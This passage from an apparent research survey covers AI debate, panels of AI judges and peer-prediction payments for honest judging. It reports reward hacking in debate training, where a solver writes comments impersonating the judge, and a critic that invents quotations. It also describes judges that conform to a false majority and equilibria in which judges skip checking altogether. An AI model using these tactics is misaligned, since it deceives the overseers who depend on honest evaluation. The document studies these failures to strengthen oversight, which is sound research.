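where TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FP the number of incorrect ones it accepts and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. A second F1 score does the same for incorrect solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all of them has an accuracy of 80 percent, but its F1 scores are 0.89 and 0, which average only 0.44.

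The table gives the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate. For correct verdicts, the last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself rather than summarizing what it had read.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Change (points) | Checked, consultancy (%) | Checked, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
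| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the one for Qwen3.5-122B shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and could point to evidence the judge could test, such as an input on which a program fails or a grid that breaks the proposed rule. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right solutions as before.

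In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, so it could add little to the judge's own assessment. The judges also stopped checking for themselves once a critic was present. Since both problems occurred together, the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing all later replies left 94 to 99 percent of the verdicts unchanged in the three successful pairings. On the programming problems, judges who heard a second consultant instead of a critic still did worse than judges who heard a debate, so the gain came from an independent check and not just from more text or computation.

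In the successful pairings, the judge's score after reading the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own, so someone who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly, without a judge. A judge becomes valuable if the critic might be dishonest, but the experiment doesn't test that because these critics had no incentive to mislead anyone.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later summary that adds mathematics problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say that debate helps only if the judge is above some threshold of ability. A reader commenting on the summary pointed out that every critic came from the same family of models as its judge. Related models might understand each other's arguments unusually well, which would exaggerate the benefit of debate, or they might miss the same errors, which would reduce it. The researchers replied that they thought the second effect more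 likely and planned to test it.

### Rewarding models for winning

All these experiments use models without further training, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. A judge that does well in a single exchange may do badly once the debaters have had thousands of attempts to learn its weaknesses. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a model learns to get the judge's approval without doing the task.

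Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this question with competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model on an AI judge's verdicts. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played two roles, solving the problem as Alice and criticizing Alice's solution as Bob. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The baseline was the same training without Bob.

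Without Bob, the judge's scores kept rising while Alice's real accuracy peaked and then fell. Alice learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of her solutions contained them. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as at the start, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters most for tasks without known answers, where nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training then. Alice's peak accuracy was only slightly higher with Bob (74.7 percent) than without (72.6 percent). Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between 72.6 and 77.3 percent.

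Some of the delay in reward hacking may come from slower learning. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half the examples trained Alice to solve problems. But late in training Alice still hadn't picked up the tricks seen in the baseline, so slower learning probably isn't the whole explanation. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why debate keeps the judge reliable.

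The result also depended on a word limit, which isn't part of the theory. In early runs without one, Bob's criticisms grew longer until he won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept Bob from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, on easier problems, solutions became more accurate but the critic also learned to win with spurious objections.

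Bob was not always honest either. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he got no reward for doing so and rarely did late in training. He pointed out steps that Alice had really skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. A separate test used a much weaker judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to keep its response under 50 words. Bob invented quotations in that test, and the judge often accepted them. Letting Alice reply made that judge more reliable and her solutions more accurate. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference, which is consistent with Elasky and colleagues' finding that one criticism is usually enough.

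Other tests suggest that the judge was a bottleneck. When Kenton and colleagues trained Bob on the correct answers to classify solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do it well. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The task makes convincing the judge harder, because the judge must decide whether Alice's final answer is right, not whether her reasoning is. Even if Bob finds a mistake, her answer may still be correct, and the judge might have to solve the whole problem to find out. This removes part of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that exposing one bad step is enough to win.

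In one set of runs, Alice was instructed to give wrong answers. Alice did so at first, but training for the judge's approval soon led Alice to ignore this instruction and solve the problems. This is encouraging, but Kenton and colleagues did not test a model that had acquired a harmful aim in training, which is much harder to unlearn than an instruction.

### Where debate helps

Most of these results make sense if debate helps only when the debaters have something the judge lacks and the judge can check it. Khan and colleagues' judges could not read the story, but they could rely on quotations that a program had verified. Similarly, a judge can easily test an input that makes a program fail, even if finding it took skill. Jiang and colleagues' judges had plenty to learn from the debaters but could not check arguments in graduate-level physics, so they ended up guessing between two experts.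 The larger models in Carro and colleagues' experiment already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate.

The people in that experiment fall in between. They knew little about the subjects, so the debaters could tell them a lot, but they could test what they heard only against general knowledge and common sense. A rise to a little under 60 percent is about what one might expect from judges who can notice a weak argument but can't verify the facts behind it. In Rahman and colleagues' study, where debaters could cite sources, the judges finished higher, at 70 percent, although they also started higher and gained less.

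This account is partly hindsight, and it doesn't predict which of the two conditions a new case will meet. Elasky and colleagues propose finding out beforehand by testing the critic and the judge separately on questions with known answers, then looking at whether the judge checks what the critic says. That is practical for code and mathematics. For questions whose answers nobody knows, developers would have to assume that a judge who checks claims carefully on the test questions will also do so on these.

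## Do several AI judges reach better verdicts than one?

If judges make different mistakes, a panel can outvote a mistake that any one of them makes. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the size of this benefit in 1785. His jury theorem concerns an odd number of judges who choose between two answers and err independently. If each judge is right with a probability p above one half, the majority is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the panel grows. For n judges, the probability that the majority is right is

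P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. Suppose three judges are each right 70 percent of the time. All three are right in 34.3 percent of cases (0.7³) and exactly two in 44.1 percent (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right in 78.4 percent. With seven such judges the figure is 87.4 percent. Below one half the effect reverses and voting makes the verdict worse, as with repeated runs of a judge that is usually wrong.

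Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that a large enough panel will almost certainly pick the right answer if the judges vote independently and each is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. With more than two possible answers, the panel can therefore be reliable even if each judge is right less than half the time.

Independence means that one judge's mistake tells us nothing about whether another judge is mistaken too. That fails as soon as some questions mislead everyone. Imagine judges who are right 90 percent of the time on three quarters of the questions and 10 percent of the time on the rest. Each is still right 70 percent of the time overall, but voting helps much less:

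| Judges | Majority right, independent errors (%) | Majority right, shared hard questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 73.6 |
| 7 | 87.4 | 74.9 |

No panel of these judges can exceed 75 percent accuracy, because adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions.

### How many judges a panel is worth

A formula in *SLMJury* shows how shared errors limit a panel. If each judge errs with probability ε, Laddha and colleagues write the variance of the panel's share of wrong votes as

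ε(1 − ε)/n × [1 + (n − 1)r]

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. For independent judges the bracket equals 1. Correlated judges therefore have the same variance as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Seven judges with r = 0.5 count as 7/4, or 1.75, independent judges. Adding more judges barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

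This approximation treats every pair of judges as equally correlated, and it describes how much the votes vary, not how often the majority is right. In the example with misleading questions, r is about 0.57 and seven judges count as 1.6 independent ones, but the ceiling of 75 percent can't be inferred from that number.

The estimate in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* comes from this formula. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94 percent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

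The right answer in this test was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose. The annotators often disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But the nine judges counted as only 2.7 independent judges on items where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed. They counted as 2.0 on RewardBench, a test with fixed answers in which the judge picks the better of two responses. Shared mistakes must therefore account for much of the correlation.

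The best single judge scored 71.8 percent on the first test, about the same as the panel, and beat the panel on three others, including RewardBench, where it scored 95.5 percent and the panel scored 92.7. But someone choosing a judge would need the right answers to know which one is best. The panel's members averaged 67.5 percent on the first test, so the panel beat a judge chosen at random by an average of 4.5 points. I think the best argument for voting is that it protects against an unlucky choice of judge, even if it rarely beats the best one.

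Giving accurate judges more weight didn't change much. The best dependable method closed 11 percent of the gap between the panel's real accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. Dropping a judge sometimes helped more. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of two other judges, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

Laddha and colleagues found even less benefit among small models that were given the correct answer. They tried all ten trios of their five best judges, and the best trio scored 89.61 percent, 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge. That difference is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.12 points, and the trio costs three times as much to run.

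Voting can still make verdicts more consistent. When Feng and colleagues combined three weaker models, the panel's verdict depended on the order of the answers in 11.6 percent of pairs, compared with 13.3 percent for its best member. On the hard pairs the improvement was smaller, from 41.5 to 40.0 percent.

### Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

Choosing judges from different developers may reduce shared errors, but how much is unclear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models that shared a developer or underlying architecture. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found only a small difference, with an error correlation of about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. The pair with the highest correlation, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini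 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers.

The nine-judge panel contained only two pairs of models from the same developer, too few to measure the effect of a shared developer well. Both studies found that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes. When the panel was reduced to the best model from each developer, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, a lower figure than for the full panel.

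In *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026) compared judges in a competition for systems that argue with a simulated user. Six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored 4,000 responses for how informative, well supported, relevant and clear they were. Scores from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 correlated at 0.84 on average, and scores from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o correlated at 0.77. Across all six judges, correlations ranged from about 0.65 to 0.91 on every criterion except clarity.

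These correlations are between the judges' scores, not their errors, so they would also be high if all the judges were right, but the official annotations suggest they weren't. In one exchange, the user argued that the Earth is round, and the system, which was supposed to disagree, argued the same thing. The annotators rejected the response on all four criteria, but all six judges approved it on all four. The best of the six had an F1 score of 0.29 on whether responses were well supported, lower than the 0.38 scored by a baseline that seems to have approved everything.

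Judges based on Llama 8B, a much smaller model, had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.27 with the six. Miyaguchi and Johnston suggest that the information such judges add is less redundant, though they don't claim the small judges are better. Low correlation can also reflect noise. If a judge that is right 90 percent of the time joins two that guess at random, each right half the time, all three err independently, but the majority is right only 70 percent of the time.

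### What discussion adds to a vote

Discussion could correct mistakes that voting doesn't, because a judge that spots a mistake can explain it to the others. To test this, Choi and colleagues had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven collections. The copies either voted immediately or discussed the questions for several rounds first. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | One copy (%) | Five vote at once (%) | Vote after 2 rounds (%) | Vote after 5 rounds (%) |
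|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.0 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.6 |

The whole improvement over a single copy came from voting, and discussion reduced it. Most of these tasks were exam questions rather than judgements of somebody else's work. In one collection, though, the task was to pick which of two responses people had preferred, and five rounds of discussion beat an immediate vote by 2 or 3 points. But all the scores on that collection were close to 50 percent, which is what guessing would give.

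Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a model in which each judge's belief is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is the standard example. The model works as follows:

1. Each judge has a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to its weight.
2. The judge reads the panel's answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time it appears.
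3. The judges answer again with the new weights.

Suppose three judges each start with a weight of 7 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.7. On average 2.1 of their three answers are right. The expected probability after one round is therefore

(7 + 2.1) / (10 + 3) = 0.7

which is where it started. The theorem says that this holds in every round, provided that the judges whose answers a judge reads have, on average, the same belief as the judge itself.

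Discussion can make a panel less accurate even though each judge's accuracy stays the same on average. A particular discussion can raise or lower each judge's probability of being right. If all three first answers happen to be wrong, that probability falls to 7/13, or 54 percent. Because all three judges have moved together, their later votes are no longer independent. By my calculation from the model, a majority vote is right 78.4 percent of the time before discussion and 78.0 percent after one round. If the judges are easier to sway, with starting weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the figure after one round falls to 74.5 percent.

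The theorem assumes that judges count answers and ignore the reasons for them. People who favour discussion expect right answers to come with better arguments and so to persuade more judges than wrong ones. The model rules this out, so it can't show that they are mistaken.

The experiments are better evidence than the mathematical model, and they don't always match its prediction that discussion leaves accuracy unchanged on average. On arithmetic, one copy of Qwen was right 81 percent of the time and a vote among five copies was right 99 percent, but after five rounds of discussion the panel's accuracy fell to 67 percent. In a test on medical questions, by contrast, copies assigned different professions reached 84.2 percent after two rounds of discussion, compared with 82.4 percent for an immediate vote.

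Choi and colleagues also tried a version in which any copy that gave the right answer had to keep it. Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9 percent, so copies must often have found the right answer and later abandoned it or been outvoted. This rule requires knowing the answers, but two practical substitutes encourage copies to stay with the majority instead. They reached about 75 and 76 percent, still slightly below an immediate vote.

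### Three roles, one set of evidence

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested discussion on deciding whether a given text supports a claim, a task closer to everyday AI judging. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat played a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert. They judged separately, read one another's arguments and judged again. A fixed rule then combined their verdicts, usually by majority. The single judge for comparison was GPT-5 mini.

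| Test | Single judge (%) | Panel (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 76.8 | 85.3 | +8.5 |
| Composed | 48.5 | 50.5 | +2.0 |
| RAGTruth | 63.8 | 65.8 | +2.0 |
| HaluEval | 82.4 | 82.9 | +0.5 |
| WiCE | 82.8 | 80.9 | −2.0 |
| SciFact | 81.3 | 76.9 | −4.4 |

Only the differences on VitaminC, Composed and SciFact are statistically reliable, and the one on Composed only brings accuracy up to about chance. The larger problem, which Ji acknowledges, is that the panel and the single judge are different models, so the 8.5-point difference on VitaminC may come from GPT-5.5 Chat itself and not from the discussion. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single judge on VitaminC, it scored 90.9 percent, more than the panel.

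Measurements of the judges' own arguments and confidence don't have this problem. Ji measured how much each second-round argument differed in meaning from what the panel had already written. The median was 0.07, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The judges' confidence in the first round correlated with their confidence in the second (0.69), but confidence correlated only weakly with whether they were right (0.10).

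The three judges tended to make the same errors despite their different roles. The errors of the advocate and the expert had a correlation of 0.86, and the average over all three pairs was 0.67, so by the formula above the panel is equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges. Two matching votes decide the verdict, so the advocate and the expert could usually outvote the skeptic, whose errors differed most from the others'. Rewriting the roles' instructions helped a little at best. Of 120 test items, 49 stayed wrong under all eight sets of instructions that Ji tried.

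Ji's explanation is that judges with the same model and evidence can become stricter or more lenient through discussion but can't learn a new fact from it. A judge could still point out details the others overlooked, but the low novelty of the second round suggests this was rare. Ji proposes giving judges different sources or tools, which this experiment didn't test.

Laddha and colleagues tested panels of three small models that criticized one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. No panel matched its strongest member working alone. The best panel, three copies of Qwen3-4B, scored 87.0 percent, while a single copy scored 87.8 percent. The best panel of different models scored 3.3 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss, so a confident mistake spreads easily.

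Discussion can also make verdicts less consistent. In Feng and colleagues' study, Qwen3-4B's verdict depended on the order of the answers for 39 percent of hard pairs when it judged alone and for 65 percent when three copies discussed each pair in the style of ChatEval. Discussion seemed to help a larger Qwen model, whose rate on the hard pairs fell from 65 to 52 percent. But the paper's main results list that model at 41 percent when judging alone, so the improvement may come from an unusually bad baseline.

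### When should a panel stop?

In the martingale model, a panel's beliefs settle over time. Each round adds the same number of answers to a growing total, so each round changes the weights less than the one before. Other update rules can keep a panel oscillating forever, as happens in revision semantics when two statements that deny each other start with the same value. In practice, developers limit the number of rounds and often add a rule for stopping earlier.

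The simplest rules stop at a majority or at unanimity. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, propose stopping when the votes are concentrated enough. They measure this by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of votes for answer i. Unanimity gives 0, and an even split over all the answers gives the maximum, H_max. Discussion ends when H falls below the threshold

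θ = H_max × (1 − e^(−0.14n))

for n judges. The threshold rises with n, so larger panels can stop with more disagreement. With four possible answers, three judges must be unanimous, because a split of two to one has an entropy of 0.92 and the threshold is 0.69. For seven judges the threshold is 1.25.

Entropy measures how scattered the votes are, not how far ahead the leading answer is. A panel of seven split four to three between two answers has an entropy of 0.99 and stops. If four judges agree and the other three each choose a different answer, the entropy is 1.66 and the discussion continues, even though the leading answer is further ahead. This doesn't happen when there are only two possible verdicts, such as accept and reject, and seven judges then stop once at least six agree.

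Bilgin and colleagues tested the rule on panels that answer questions, with up to five rounds. It did best with seven members and ten possible answers, where it generally matched or slightly beat the other rules, and it usually needed less text than stopping at a majority. On yes-or-no questions about contracts, one model working alone did better than panels of three. GPT-5 mini scored 83.4 percent alone and 80.6 percent in its best panel.

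Adding an outside judge to score the arguments helped weak panels most. Three copies of the small model Phi-4 reached 67.2 percent on one exam this way. But the outside judge was GPT-5 mini, a much stronger model, which may have recognized the right answers without the arguments.

### Settling by giving way

All of these stopping rules detect agreement, and judges can reach agreement just by adopting the majority's verdict, as in the invented panel that settled on a falsehood about the Concorde. This can take several rounds. If a lone dissenter among three judges has a one in four chance of switching to the majority's verdict in each round, and the other two never change theirs, the panel has a 76 percent chance of being unanimous after five rounds and a 94 percent chance after ten.

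Such agreement can mislead readers of the verdict. If three judges are each right 70 percent of the time and vote independently, a unanimous verdict is right 92.7 percent of the time (0.343 / 0.370). If dissenters then always give way to the majority, every verdict becomes unanimous, but only 78.4 percent are right. A developer who sees only the final votes can't tell whether the judges agreed from the start, so it makes sense to record the votes before any discussion.

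Carro and colleagues observed this kind of conformity among AI judges that had just read a debate. Some members of each panel were given a true belief about the subject in their instructions, and the others a false one. Panels had three or seven members, and the majority always had one more judge than the minority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer during deliberation 25.1 percent of the time, and judges in the majority 8.2 percent. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8 and 5.1 percent.

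Deliberation moved judges on both sides towards the middle. Accuracy fell from 97.1 to 84.7 percent among those with the true belief and rose from 3.9 to 15.3 percent among those with the false one. The average of the two groups hardly changed, going from 50.5 to 50.0 percent, as the martingale model would predict.

The four ways of reaching a verdict gave these results for three copies of Claude:

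| Method | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Vote weighted by confidence | 55.3 |
| Simple majority vote | 53.8 |
| Deliberation, each judge free to disagree | 50.0 |
| Deliberation until consensus | 44.0 |

Forced consensus did significantly worse than each of the other methods. Nearly all the loss came from panels where most judges had the true belief. Their accuracy fell from 92.6 to 81.9 percent during deliberation. Accuracy in panels with a false majority rose only from about 5 to 6 percent, assuming the two kinds of panel were equally common. Under forced consensus, one mistaken judge won over two correct ones more often than one correct judge won over two mistaken ones.

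Correct judges in the minority also gave in to the majority more often than mistaken ones when there was no consensus rule (25.8 percent versus 17.7 percent), even though they had reported more confidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that the false position may have been more persuasive, or that judges may have held more firmly to a falsehood they were assigned. The difference was not statistically significant in a comparison that accounted for confidence, so the evidence that judges conform is much stronger than the evidence that falsehood has an advantage.

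### Mixed panels and larger ones

Panels that mixed different models did better than panels of identical judges. Deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but lowered it from 50.9 to 48.1 percent in panels of seven identical judges. In the mixed panels, mistaken judges in the minority gave way more often than correct ones, 27.8 percent against 11.1 percent. With three judges, the differences were in the same direction but could be due to chance.

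The variety of the judges may not explain the mixed panels' results, because these panels differed in other ways too. Their members' instructions included personal backgrounds, and some of the models were easier to talk out of an assigned falsehood than Claude was. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in mixed panels, so an immediate vote might have done as well as deliberation.

Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference under any method. Accuracy rose from 53.8 to 56.3 percent with simple voting and from 55.3 to 62.1 percent with weighted voting, but the weighted panels of seven were already ahead before the debate. This is a weak test of Condorcet's theorem, because adding judges helps when most of the new ones are likely to be right, and the experimenters gave half of the seven-judge panels a four-to-three majority for the falsehood. The design is better suited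 to showing what judges do when they disagree than how large a panel should be.

Human panels appeared to gain more from voting, although Carro and colleagues simulated these panels by combining people's individual verdicts afterwards. The majority was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it, the highest for any human arrangement in the study.

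Part of that gain comes from a lower starting point. Individual accuracy in these groups rose from about 47 percent before the debate to about 61 percent after it. Because people were right less than half the time before the debate, combining their votes made the result worse, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. After the debate, simple voting added only a percentage point or two to individual accuracy, and weighting votes by confidence added about four.

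Talking to one another didn't help people either. Groups of two to four discussed the question for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy fell from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. When people deliberated with two AI models instead, their accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which could be chance. One model always argued for the true statement and the other for the false one, so the person was in effect judging a second debate.

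## Can models be rewarded for honest assessments when nobody knows the answer?

Voting and discussion can only combine what the judges report, and a judge may have a reason to report something other than what it found. If developers know the right answers, they can train a judge by rewarding it for correct answers. If they don't, the obvious substitute is to reward it for agreeing with other judges, but then a judge that finds a flaw in an answer most others accept will get a higher reward for accepting the answer than for reporting the flaw.

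Economists studied this problem for product reviews and surveys long before language models. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed peer prediction, which treats each judge's report as a forecast of another judge's report and pays the first judge according to the forecast's accuracy.

### A payment that favours honesty

Miller and colleagues illustrate the method with product ratings, but the same numbers can describe two judges checking an AI system's answers. Suppose half the answers are right. Each judge finds no flaw in 85 percent of the right answers and 45 percent of the wrong ones, and the judges' errors are independent.

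If a judge found no flaw, there is a 71 percent chance that the other judge found none. If it found a flaw, that chance falls to 54 percent. Even a judge that found a flaw should therefore expect the other to accept the answer, so a reward for agreement would lead it to say "right".

Peer prediction instead pays the logarithm of the probability that a judge's report implies for the other judge's report. If the first judge says "right", it earns ln 0.71 = −0.34 when the other says "right" and ln 0.29 = −1.24 when the other says "wrong". (Adding a constant makes the payments positive without changing the incentives.) If the other judge is honest, a judge that found a flaw can expect:

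- for saying "wrong": 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69
- for saying "right": 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

A judge that found no flaw can expect −0.60 for saying so and −0.66 for lying. Neither judge gains by lying, so honest reporting by both is an equilibrium.

The scheme's designer has to know how often judges find flaws in right answers and how often they find them in wrong ones, and the judges have to accept those figures. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings. Larger rewards can outweigh a judge's other interests, but only if the designer knows roughly how strong those interests are.

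### Ignoring the answer can pay more

The same payments have other equilibria, in which neither judge needs to look at the answer.

| What both judges do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report honestly | −0.63 |
| Always say "right" | −0.34 |
| Always say "wrong" | −0.78 |

If the other judge always says "right", saying "right" scores −0.34 and saying "wrong" scores −0.62, regardless of the answer being judged. Both judges score higher by always saying "right" than by being honest. As with statements that have several consistent assignments, the reports alone don't show which equilibrium to trust. According to *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), honesty typically isn't the equilibrium with the highest reward, although a modified reward rule can make it so.

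One such change compares verdicts across several items. A judge gains a point for agreeing with the other judge's verdict on the same item and loses a point for agreeing with the other's verdict on a different item. In the example, honest judges would agree 62.5 percent of the time on the same item and 54.5 percent of the time on different items, so they score 0.08 on average. Judges that always say "right" agree every time in both comparisons, so they score zero. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves that uninformative reports are still equilibria under this rule but score zero. However, two judges that both reverse every verdict also average 0.08, because they agree as often as honest ones.

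A trained model may not reach the equilibrium with the highest reward, because training moves in small steps from wherever the model starts. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) studies judges whose findings vary by degree but who can only report "high" or "low". When judges are rewarded simply for agreeing and keep adjusting their cut-off between the two, they tend to drift until they all give the same report.

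### Answers that are more common than predicted

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removes the need to know the judges' error rates. Each judge gives a verdict and also predicts what share of judges will give each verdict. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, write the score for a verdict as

score = log (actual share / geometric mean of predicted shares)

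Suppose 40 percent of judges answer "wrong" when the average prediction was 25 percent. Each of them scores ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47. The other 60 percent answer "right", against an average prediction of 72 percent, and each scores ln(0.60 / 0.72) = −0.18. The minority verdict scores higher because it was more common than predicted.

The earlier numbers show why this encourages honesty. A judge that found a flaw will predict that 46 percent of the others find one, but judges that found none will predict only 29 percent. By the first judge's estimate, the average prediction will therefore be too low, so answering "wrong" should bring the higher reward. The same reasoning favors "right" for a judge that found no flaw.

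Weaver and Prelec tested this on 133 people, who said which of 71 names and terms they recognized. The researchers had invented 24 of them, which gave them an independent way to check whether the score worked. People paid by the score claimed to recognize fewer invented items than a control group did, and about as many real ones. This held even when they also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to recognize.

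The theory assumes a large group of people who share the same starting beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule. Prelec (2019), in *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, adds the assumption that they care only about their scores. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the score to train models not to tell users what they want to hear, notes that honesty can stop being an equilibrium with only three respondents. It also describes a training group whose answers had all collapsed onto one option while the predictions had not. The score can reward such a collapse. If every judge says "right" and the average prediction for "right" is 72 percent, each judge scores ln (1 / 0.72) = 0.33.

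### Language models that pay one another

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had three models of about 7 billion parameters judge a fourth model's answers. They divide each batch of answers into two groups and pay judge i

pᵢ = Σ det(M₁) × det(M₂), summed over the other judges

Each M is a two-by-two table that counts how often judge i and another judge gave each pair of verdicts. Its determinant is the number of answers both accepted times the number both rejected, minus the product of the two disagreement counts. Suppose each group has four answers, two of them right. For two accurate judges, the determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 = 4 in each group, so the reward is 4 × 4 = 16. A judge that accepts everything gets a reward of 0.

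After each round, the method shifts the judges' verdict probabilities towards verdicts with higher rewards, without retraining the models. The table compares the final majority vote with the best of four other methods and with the most accurate individual judge before any adjustment.

| Test | Best other method (%) | Best judge alone (%) | Peer elicitation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6 | 90.4 | 91.8 |
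| ARC-Challenge | 78.0 | 82.9 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 60.0 | 62.7 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 18.1 | 17.4 | 22.5 |

The gain is up to 11 points over the other methods but 1 to 8 points over the best judge. On GPQA, even the improved score is below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The two weaker judges improved most, from 42 and 46 percent to about 69 percent on MMLU. Chen, Zhu and colleagues didn't test a version in which the judges simply moved towards their majority, so it is unclear how much the payment rule contributed.

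A judge that reverses all its verdicts gets −4 in each group and still earns 16. The method avoids this by starting near behaviour assumed to be truthful and staying close to it. Its guarantee also requires the judges' errors to be independent once the truth is known. Chen, Zhu and colleagues argue that running the models separately is enough, but the research on panels found that separate models often share errors. If all three judges accepted long answers and rejected short ones, they could earn the full payment. A judge that switched to correct verdicts would then earn nothing on average if length were unrelated to correctness.

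### Weak experts and stronger models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score the models that answer questions instead of asking a judge for verdicts. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer A_t is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer A_s. The second model earns

log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t)

If reading A_s raises the probability from 2 to 6 percent, its author receives a reward of ln 3 = 1.10. The expert doesn't need to know which answer is right. In theory, if everyone starts with the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. If their beliefs differ, the result holds approximately for a large and varied group.

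To test the score as a training reward, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well. However, three of the four models whose answers produced the scores were honest.

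Small experts were also better at telling honest models from deceptive ones. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the experts' size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert that can't solve a problem has to rely on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and earns a lower score.

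The method is less good at finding correct answers. This table gives the correlation between a model's score for an answer and whether the answer was right:

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

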